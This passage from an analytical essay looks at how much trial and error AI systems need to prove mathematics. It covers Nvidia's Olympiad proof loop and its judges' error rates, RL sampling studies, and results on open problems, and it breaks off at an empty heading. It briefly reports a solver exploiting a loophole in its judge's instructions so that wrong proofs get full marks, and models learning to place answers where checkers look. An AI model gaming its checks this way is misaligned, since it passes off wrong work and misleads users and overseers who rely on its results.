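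In the first round, each version makes 128 attempts at a problem, for a total of 384. Nvidia divides these among eight prompts so that the attempts don't all take the same approach. For example, one prompt instructs the model to give a few small intermediate claims before the main proof, and another to look for counterexamples.

The example-trained version and the RL version then each judge every proof eight times. Each time, a proof gets 1 if it is complete and correct, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal error. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1.

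If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-scoring ones and sends each to all three versions, along with up to eight of the judges' criticisms. Each version writes four revisions of each proof, which makes up to 192 revisions a round. The search stops at the end of a round in which a proof passes, or after eight rounds. If no proof ever passes, a problem can take 1,728 attempts and 27,648 judgments. Finally, the three versions score the best candidates from 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

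### What each problem took

The token counts below include tokens used to write, revise and judge proofs. "To proof" means all the tokens the system had used by the time the submitted proof was ready.

| Problem | Official points | Round | Million tokens to proof | Million tokens in total | GPU-hours to proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 | 218 | 12 | 459 |
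| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 | 318 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 | 641 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 | 231 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 | 253 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 | 650 | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 707 | 2,310 | 1,464 | 4,785 |

Proving Problem 2 took about 40 times as many tokens as proving Problem 1. Students also found Problem 2 much harder. Their median score on it was 1, compared with 7 on Problem 1, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a test of public models by the maker of an AI coding tool.

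Neither total shows how many attempts the system needed. The 2.31 billion tokens include a lot of work that didn't affect the result. On Problem 1, the system used 97% of its tokens to finish a round that had already produced the winning proof. The 707 million tokens depend partly on which of many parallel attempts finished first. The proof of Problem 1 that appeared after 5.57 million tokens could have been the only correct one among the 384 attempts or one of hundreds.

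More than half of the tokens went to Problems 3 and 6, on which the system scored one point each. All six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes of the start of their sessions, and none improved in the remaining hours. Nvidia then let the search continue past the deadline. The system found no better solution to Problem 3, but after nearly eight and a half hours it found one to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave that solution 4 points out of 7. The system had used 1.26 billion tokens on Problem 6 by the time it found this solution, four times as many as it took to reach the submitted proof.

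### How often the judges were wrong

To measure its judges' errors, Nvidia collected 300 proofs for 30 development problems, including the 25 that the contest panel had accepted and 275 that it hadn't. It deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs. A jury of three models from other companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, decided which proofs were correct.

| Judges | Favourable judgments required | False accepts | False rejects |
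|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Example-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| General and example-trained | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| RL and example-trained (contest panel) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and example-trained | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and example-trained | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The contest panel rejected about four out of five correct proofs. Nvidia chose such strict judges because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a correct proof that is rejected usually stays near the top of the pool, where the system can revise it or still submit it if nothing better turns up.

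Allowing two unfavourable judgments out of 16 would have recovered about 27 correct proofs but let in about 28 wrong ones.

Which judges are combined also matters. The example-trained version alone accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding the RL version removed six of them, while adding the general version removed only two. If the general version's mistakes were independent of the example-trained version's, about two or three wrong proofs should have got past both, but six did.

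The contest panel still accepted two wrong proofs. One had a small flaw in its logical wording, and the jury gave it 6 points. The other relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a simple counterexample refutes its answer. All three versions gave both proofs full marks in all 24 judgments, so requiring more agreement among these models wouldn't have caught either one.

The 1.1% false-accept rate also measures only disagreement with other language models, and the contest showed that those models can make the same mistakes. At the deadline, Nvidia's judges and the outside jury of models both put the system's total at about 32 points. The official total was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which both sets of models had graded too generously because of what Nvidia calls a shared blind spot.

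Even the measured error rates would be too high for a very hard problem. They are close to the rates in the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 was right and only 2% of accepted answers were right. The panel did much better on the 300 proofs mainly because about 41% of them were correct to begin with.

### More attempts or a different model

Nvidia also tested whether it's better to take more attempts from one model or to add another model. The jury scored the top-ranked proof for each of the 30 development problems, which are worth 210 points in total.

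| First-round attempts per problem | Billion tokens | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury score out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 by the RL version | 0.76 | 13 | 135 |
| 256 by the RL version | 1.59 | 14 | 139 |
| 128 by the RL version, 64 by the example-trained version | 1.55 | 15 | 159 |
| 128 by each of these two versions | 2.36 | 18 | 159 |
| 128 by each of all three versions | 2.67 | 18 | 158 |

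Doubling the RL version's attempts added 4 points. Using the same number of tokens on the example-trained version added 24, even though that version is weaker on its own. With 128 attempts from each, only the example-trained version produced accepted proofs for five of the problems, and another 128 attempts by the RL version solved just one of those five.

The basic formula predicts this if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is close to zero on some problems for one model but not for the other. Iyengar, in contrast, found that models from two different companies failed on largely the same problems. The models here descend from the same model, so different training may matter more than a different developer. Part of the effect could come from the judging. The RL version was the only judge, and it rejects many correct proofs, so some problems that seem out of reach for one version may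 seem so only because the judge happened to reject its correct proofs.

Revising also seems to help more than starting again. In a separate run where the RL version did all the work, it had accepted proofs for 7 problems after 128 attempts each, 12 after one round of 128 revisions, and 23 after eight rounds. The first round of revisions therefore added five problems, compared with one from 128 fresh attempts in the other experiment. The two experiments had different acceptance rules, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the criticism helps the model choose what to try next.

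Nvidia tried to reduce computation by dropping weak attempts early. The system judged each proof three times instead of 64, then kept only the top 32 candidates for revision. To test this shortcut, Nvidia looked at problems that the normal system had solved in the second round or later and traced each accepted proof back to its initial attempt. The shortcut would have discarded that attempt for 44% of the problems. Human experts graded 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem whose statement left out some assumptions.

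The early judgments were still better than chance. If each problem had 128 first attempts, as in Nvidia's other single-model runs, keeping 32 at random would have lost 75% of the useful ones. But the model, which could recognise many finished proofs, was much less reliable at judging which unfinished ones were worth continuing. That is the same skill Aschenbrenner's senior researcher had in knowing which experiments to skip.

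### Earlier loops and the proofs that fooled them

Nvidia's loop adapts one from DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built in 2025. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek's loop with others on 30 hard Olympiad-style problems from the IMO-ProofBench benchmark. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9%, but it could make up to 64,000 model calls and use 8 billion tokens on one problem, at an estimated cost of $3,000.

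Another loop, by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest problems. It runs many copies of a process in which a model criticises a proof in one call and revises it in another, for about 20 rounds. A single Olympiad problem may need up to 100 runs, or thousands of calls. On the harder benchmark, human experts gave the loop's solutions a score of only 24%, despite a budget of more than $300 a problem.

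On 28 of the 30 problems, the loop produced a solution that its own judge gave full marks five times in a row, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a loophole in the judge's instructions that the solver exploited.

They call the general problem a cognitive well. A loop revises a proof until the judge accepts it, either because the proof is now right or because the judge can't detect the remaining mistake. Each round of criticism removes the mistakes that are easy to spot and leaves the others, so the false-accept rate can rise as the search goes on, whereas the simple theory treats it as fixed. Kripner and Straka's prover had the same problem when its search found a gap in the software around Lean.

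Dang and colleagues' system checks doubtful claims separately from the proof. Suppose a proof depends on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n. The claim holds for every n up to 39, so a judge reading a convincing argument might accept it. The system would ask one fresh copy of the model to prove the claim and another to disprove it, without showing either the original argument. The second copy only has to find n = 40, which gives 41 × 41. The system then adds the disproof to the material for the next round, so that the solver can drop the false claim.

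With this method and only about four candidate solutions at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.6% at about $9 a problem, as marked by an automatic grader with reference solutions. Human experts marked full runs with two older Gemini models, and their scores were close to the automatic grader's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Huang and Yang had also used, the method more than doubled their score for less than a tenth of the cost.

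Most of this gain came from better checking. When Dang and colleagues compared their prompt for writing proofs with Huang and Yang's on 30 easier problems, the average scores were almost the same, 5.10 and 4.92 out of 7. So the loops that made many attempts needed a large part of them because their checking was unreliable.

The underlying models scored much lower without the loop. A single call to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.8% on the hard problems, compared with 85.7% for the full method. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the score rose from 15.2% to 66.7%.

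### One attempt at each problem

A few months later, Anthropic tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on the six problems of the 2026 contest without any loop. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, with no tools and no judge to send a proof back. Each solution could use at most 256,000 tokens, including the reasoning before the final proof.

Three models judged all 24 solutions correct, using marking schemes that Anthropic had checked against published solutions. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem and gave all six full marks. Anthropic had picked these six in advance by their position in the packet.

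This comes closer to insight, as defined here, than any other Olympiad result so far, because the system didn't choose among finished proofs or learn from a checker's objections. However, one attempt ran out of tokens and Anthropic replaced it with another at a lower reasoning setting, so the model made at least 25 attempts to produce the 24 solutions.

Four successes in four attempts is a small sample for any one problem. At the usual 95% level, it is compatible with a success rate as low as 47%, but even at that rate the model would need only about two attempts on average.

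The 256,000 tokens also allow plenty of trial and error during the reasoning. They equal roughly 190,000 words, about the length of two novels, while an Olympiad proof usually fills a few pages.

### What public models cost

Cline ran eight public models on the same six problems. Each model could only submit a solution, and other models graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them.

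| Model | Score out of 42 | Scores on Problems 1 to 6 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | $2.39 |
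| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | $0.23 |

These prices understate the trial and error involved. Cline ran every model several times, partly to fix faults in its own software, and kept each model's best score on each problem, but it lists the price of only the single best run. The score may therefore draw on more runs than the price covers. Cline doesn't say how many runs it made.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's 12-cent gold medal is also uncertain, because 9 of its 30 points came from partial solutions. It fully solved three problems, while Nvidia's system fully solved four and got only 2 of its 30 points from partial solutions. In Nvidia's test, the model judges gave too much partial credit on hard problems, by about 2 points in total. The same error here would lower DeepSeek V4 Flash's score to 28, below the gold-medal score of 29. Cline's graders may have been more accurate, since they had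 reference solutions and Nvidia's did not.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is better supported, because other groups have reported the same perfect score. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report one such score on a version of the contest that required a Lean proof of every problem. In their system, one copy of a model writes proofs, another reviews them, and Lean checks the result. GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six problems with this system, and also with a simpler one that lacked the independent reviewer. Kimi K3 went from four problems to six when it also had the reviewer and a library of earlier results.

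The same experiment shows how much a checker can matter even for a strong model. On 50 Putnam problems stated in Lean, Zhang and colleagues compared a single answer from each model, the same model with tools to run code and check its work, and their full system.

| Model | Single answer | With tools | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
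| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4 | 13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol went from solving 3 problems to 46 once it could check its work. It probably didn't lack the mathematical ideas for the other 43, since it does well on Olympiad problems in ordinary language. A Lean proof fails if a single name or symbol is wrong, so it's hard to get hundreds of lines right without running Lean. For this model, the tools may mostly have helped fix errors in writing the proofs. The weaker models gained little from tools but a lot from the full system. That system also ran for longer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unequal computing budgets may have affected the comparison. They call these Putnam results provisional.

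In *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math reports token counts for its own Lean prover. The first three problems each took 6 to 8 million tokens and about two to three hours. The last problem took 21 million tokens and more than eight hours. The prover solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. Its proof of the first problem has 652 lines.

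### Do stronger models need fewer attempts?

Claude Opus 5 was limited to 256,000 tokens for each of six solutions, so it could have used at most about 1.5 million tokens on one complete set of proofs, or slightly more with the repeated attempt. Nvidia's system used 2.31 billion, about 1,500 times as many, and scored 12 points lower. This comparison does not establish that a better model replaced 1,500 attempts with one.

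Much of that ratio arises because Nvidia's total includes thousands of judgments and all the work done after a proof was ready. Nvidia also fixed the number of first attempts in advance, so even an easy problem got 384. Up to the winning proof, Nvidia's system used about 22 times Opus 5's limit on Problem 1, 80 times on Problem 4, and nearly 900 times on Problem 2. Individual attempts were similar in length. On the development problems, Nvidia's three versions averaged about 230,000 tokens per attempt.

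Problems 3 and 6 give better evidence, because the comparison there hardly depends on counting tokens. Nvidia's system made hundreds of attempts at each, with criticism and revision, and didn't solve either by the deadline. Opus 5 solved both in all four of its attempts, according to the model judges, so a single attempt by the stronger model achieved more than extensive search with the weaker one.

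However, contest officials marked Nvidia's proofs, while Anthropic arranged the marking of its own model's. Human experts confirmed one of Opus 5's four solutions to each problem. Only model judges marked the other three, and model judges had scored Nvidia's proofs too high on these same two problems. It's therefore fairly safe to say that Opus 5 can solve Problems 3 and 6 in one attempt, but less certain that it nearly always does.

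The answers are unlikely to have been in Opus 5's training data. The Olympiad took place in July, and Anthropic had used problems from June 2026 in another mathematics test to avoid any overlap with that data. Similar problems could still have been in it.

Results from Anthropic's models suggest the same trend. A single call to Opus 4.6 scored under 24% on the hard benchmark, and Opus 5 later solved a whole Olympiad one attempt at a time. The problems were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but easier questions are unlikely to explain all of it.

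None of these comparisons includes training. Nvidia's RL version learned from batches of 2,048 attempts, so a single update to the model used more attempts than the 1,728 the finished system could make on any contest problem. Anthropic hasn't published the equivalent figures for Opus 5.

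## Training experiments: new reasoning or better sampling

Much of the trial and error behind these systems happens in training, and researchers disagree about what that training adds. Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards may teach a model to reason in new ways, or only make it more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach by luck. Either would raise first-attempt scores. But a model that only became more reliable would still be limited to the ideas it started with, which would matter a lot in research.

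### One attempt and many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL by giving both many attempts at each problem. If RL teaches new reasoning, a model should solve problems after RL that it couldn't solve before, however many attempts it had.

The mathematics tests used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and six benchmarks, from school word problems to AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Other tests covered programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

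As training continued in one run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The untrained version of one model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained version could. Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems.

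An invented example shows how training can raise one score and lower the other. Half the problems in a test are ordinary and half are hard. Before training, a model solves an ordinary problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. After training, the rates are 80% and 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
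| 256 | Nearly 100% | 61% |

With 256 attempts, a 2% chance almost always produces a success, but a 0.1% chance does so only 23% of the time.

The most common training method, GRPO, can easily cause such losses. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a training weight:

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 each, the right ones get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems therefore teach the model nothing. A problem with a 2% success rate produces eight failures 85% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model and can make the rare solution even rarer. *When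 RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that losses will be concentrated on such rarely solved problems. (RLVR means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

### Better sampling without training

If RL mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the model before RL should achieve similar results. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by raising the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power and rescaling. If a model writes one solution half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, the first one's share rises to 89%. This method helps only if more likely solutions tend to be right.

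Computing these probabilities exactly would mean listing every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to determine whether to keep the new one. It uses no checker. The table gives first-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
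|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Low temperature, a standard setting that favours the most likely next word at each step, recovered two-thirds of the RL gain in mathematics on its own. Karan and Du's method recovered 87%, using about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Unlike RL, their method didn't reduce the share of problems solved when the model had many attempts.

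The size of the RL gain also depends on how researchers measure the starting point. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured 64.5% for the same untrained model on the same mathematics benchmark. They used a lower temperature and accepted a correct answer in any of the boxes the model drew around its results. They think that in short RL runs, models partly learn to put the answer where it will be checked.

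### Longer training on more varied tasks

Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) challenged the sceptics by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of task, including logic puzzles. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes the training as lasting thousands of steps. ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the model could explore enough. They reported that their trained model surpassed the original on tasks where the original had done poorly.

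In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's developers, tested ProRL's models question by question. The original and ProRL-trained versions of each model got the same number of attempts, at least 1,024 per question and up to 16,384. Of 3,404 questions, the original model and ProRL's second version both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. Only ProRL's version solved another 48, and only the original solved the remaining 175.

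Some of these changes must be luck, since a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance suggests a real loss.

Results on individual puzzles partly support both sides. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the original scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the original 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead even with the most attempts tested. Long training on varied tasks can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves, but here ProRL lost more solvable problems than it gained.

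### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. On AIME, 1,024 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer 64% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the contest took place after the base model's training data had been collected.

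The result depends on the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that assessed the reasoning of much larger models. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some hard cases by hand. The advantage was also less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems themselves. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could classify. These samples are small, but the untrained models also caught up in programming, where passing a full set of software tests by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably inflate the untrained models' AIME scores, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

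### Problems the untrained model never solves

The best evidence for new reasoning comes from problems on which the untrained model fails every time. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such problems from an old computer game about robot factories, using a programming language they invented. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

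Ordinary RL failed too, because no attempt ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each software test that a program passed. This improved the programs but produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The 12,800 initial failures are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 2 in 10,000, so solutions may have been extremely rare rather than absent. In practice, the model gained a skill it didn't have before. But the training was far from insight, since 450 steps at the default 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts per puzzle would take about 346,000 attempts.

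RL can also build new skills by combining old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned the functions f and g separately, without seeing the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught it to combine them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that RL could teach a model to combine skills only after it had mastered them separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), mastering the separate skills wasn't enough. RL extended two-step combinations to longer ones, but it brought no improvement when the model had never seen a combination.

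Larger models also benefit from practice on combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on added problems that chain two questions together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74%. RL has done much worse when a problem needs a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero on most such problems after RL, and Sun and colleagues also found them the hardest.

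### What the 2026 experiments add

Chen and colleagues explain why the number of problems solved with many attempts can fall even while a model learns something new. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, 256 attempts will probably solve it almost every time. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. On two benchmarks, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

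They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Their version of RL gives failures a negative reward instead of ignoring them, so the model becomes less likely to repeat them and tries other approaches. After this training, the model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks than the untrained model did. Their final method, which concentrates training on problems where all attempts failed, raised that share from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. On three larger benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points.

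Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on worked solutions, and then used RL. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve.

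The effect of RL also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL only sharpened a model that had already been trained on solutions to the same questions. When RL started directly from a pretrained model, both first-attempt accuracy and the share of questions solved within 32 attempts rose. Thirty-two is a fairly small number of attempts, since models without RL in other studies sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with RL-trained ones.

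In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that RL changed which answers models gave in arithmetic without changing how they represented reasoning errors internally. The newest evidence thus favours Yue and colleagues' account, in which ordinary RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. However, RL can also add abilities when partial credit, component skills or a better choice of problems gives the model something to learn from.

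### Rewards for answers, steps and whole proofs

A reward for the final answer treats every part of a solution alike. Wen and colleagues prove that it still favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning. For example, suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and get it 30% of the time. Training will favour the sound attempts, but a quarter of the rewarded attempts will be unsound. In Wen and colleagues' training run, many right answers still came with flawed reasoning after the model had learned to answer most of the easier questions.

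Lean can give more precise feedback. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) reward individual proof steps as well as complete proofs. If a ten-step proof first fails at step three, the method credits the first two steps as valid and treats the rest as wrong.

Given 64 attempts per problem, one prover scored 59.2% on MiniF2F after this training, up from 56.7%, but its score on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, barely changed from about 19%. These figures compare the prover before and after all the extra training, so step rewards may account for only part of the gain. Kim and Yun report that step rewards did better than whole-proof rewards in most settings. Partial feedback should matter most when no complete attempt succeeds. This prover already solved many problems and so had complete proofs to learn from, which may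 be why its gain was small compared with Sun and colleagues' jump from 0% to 100%.

For proofs in ordinary language, the reward has to come from a person or a model judge. There is little direct evidence on how well such rewards teach new reasoning, but false accepts are a danger here too. When correct proofs are very rare, even a judge that accepts only 1% of wrong ones will mostly reward wrong proofs. Feedback is therefore more reliable on problems the model already solves fairly often, where RL mainly makes it more likely to produce solutions it can already find, than on problems where it most needs new ideas.

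### Where the trial and error goes

Sharpening still produces insight as defined here, because a model that once needed many attempts now needs few, and no longer needs a checker to pick out the successful one. But training required both the many attempts and the checker.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each and 20 passes, took about 1.2 million attempts. Training with GRPO raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench, a benchmark of competition problems, from 28.5% to 39.6%. The untrained model reached 38.5% with two attempts per problem and a perfect checker. Training therefore saved roughly one attempt per problem, and the model would have to solve about a million problems to save as many attempts as training used.

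This can be an excellent trade-off for a mathematics model that millions of people use without a checker, but a poor one when each attempt is an expensive experiment. Karan and Du's method needs no additional training, but it can't help much when the ideas the model is most likely to produce are wrong.

### What small models can show about frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, because researchers need a copy of the model from before RL and enough computing power to sample it thousands of times. The results show what RL can do and how it can fail, but not how much of a frontier model's ability comes from RL, because frontier developers can train for longer, on more varied problems and with better feedback.

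Larger models may have smaller net losses. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two 14-billion-parameter models lost only 15 and 7 more questions than they gained, compared with 127 for ProRL's second version. The training methods also differed, so size may not be the reason. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that models with 35 and 120 billion parameters could occasionally solve difficult tasks before RL, so rare successes aren't limited to small models.

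A frontier developer could test this directly by publishing the same model's success rates on a new Olympiad before and after RL, with thousands of attempts at each problem. Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison for Claude Opus 5, which solved the 2026 problems without a loop. If the model could have solved them once in a million attempts before RL, RL only made an existing ability more reliable. But without RL, finding a proof would have taken about a million attempts and a checker reliable enough to recognise it.

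## Proofs of open problems and how they were found

An Olympiad problem is known to have a proof that uses methods a school student can learn and that a strong contestant can find in an afternoon. An open problem is one that mathematicians have posed but not solved. Its proof may need hundreds of pages or a tool from a distant field, and the statement may be false. If nobody has solved it, the solution can't have been in a model's training data. A proof of an open problem is therefore better evidence of original work than a contest score, though it doesn't show how many attempts the work took.

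Some problems labelled open have already been solved. Google DeepMind tested its research agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 of Erdős's problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the study counted 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, which Aletheia may have seen in training. The other five looked new, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of new solutions at four.

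### Counting the failures too

Four or five new solutions from 700 problems is a success rate below 1%. AlphaProof Nexus, which checks its proofs with Lean, solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%.

Success rates are much higher on questions that somebody has already answered in private. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. No model could have read the answers, but each question was known to have one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about five of the ten and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions.

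Aletheia's success rate was therefore about a hundred times higher on First Proof than on the Erdős problems. It may have had more computing time per question on First Proof, but differences between the problems probably explain most of the gap. Each First Proof question was a step that a working mathematician had recently completed. Erdős problems stay on the open list only until someone solves them, so over time the list contains a larger share of hard ones.

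For the first batch of First Proof, the organisers let anyone work on the questions for a week, set no rules about human help and didn't grade the results. For the second batch, they tested four systems themselves and appointed expert referees (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). One was ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates calls to publicly available models. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the referees judged six of its ten solutions correct or in need of only minor revisions. GPT-5.5 Pro, given a single query per problem, solved four of the nine problems in the comparison at about $12 each.

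That single query is close to the one-attempt test for insight. Each solution cost about $27, including the cost of the five failures. ProofCouncil's extra calls produced two more solutions on the same nine problems.

| Test | System | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | Aletheia | 700 | 4 or 5 | Under 1% |
| Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
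| First Proof, first batch | OpenAI internal model | 10 | About 5 | 50% |
| First Proof, first batch | Aletheia | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| First Proof, second batch | ProofCouncil | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| First Proof, second batch | GPT-5.5 Pro, single query | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | OpenAI internal model | About 4,000 | Up to 372 | Up to 9% |

### One prompt and three hours

The last row comes from a release that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contains 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most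 results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

Three hours is very little for a research result, so the model must have produced good ideas fairly often on these problems. But if each problem it failed to solve also took three hours, the whole project took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results.

The 9% is also an upper limit on the share of problems solved. Some of the results make substantial progress on a problem without settling it, and about half of all the results were still unverified at the time of release. If all the unverified ones turned out to be wrong, the share would fall below 5%. OpenAI gave the number of problems it attempted, but it may have run each prompt more than once. With ten runs per problem, fewer than 1% of the runs would have succeeded.

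Running the same 4,000 prompts again would help to separate skill from luck. If the model solved nearly the same problems, it could reliably solve problems of that kind at the first attempt. If it solved a different few hundred, each success would depend heavily on chance, and a laboratory could expect to get more proofs by trying again.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

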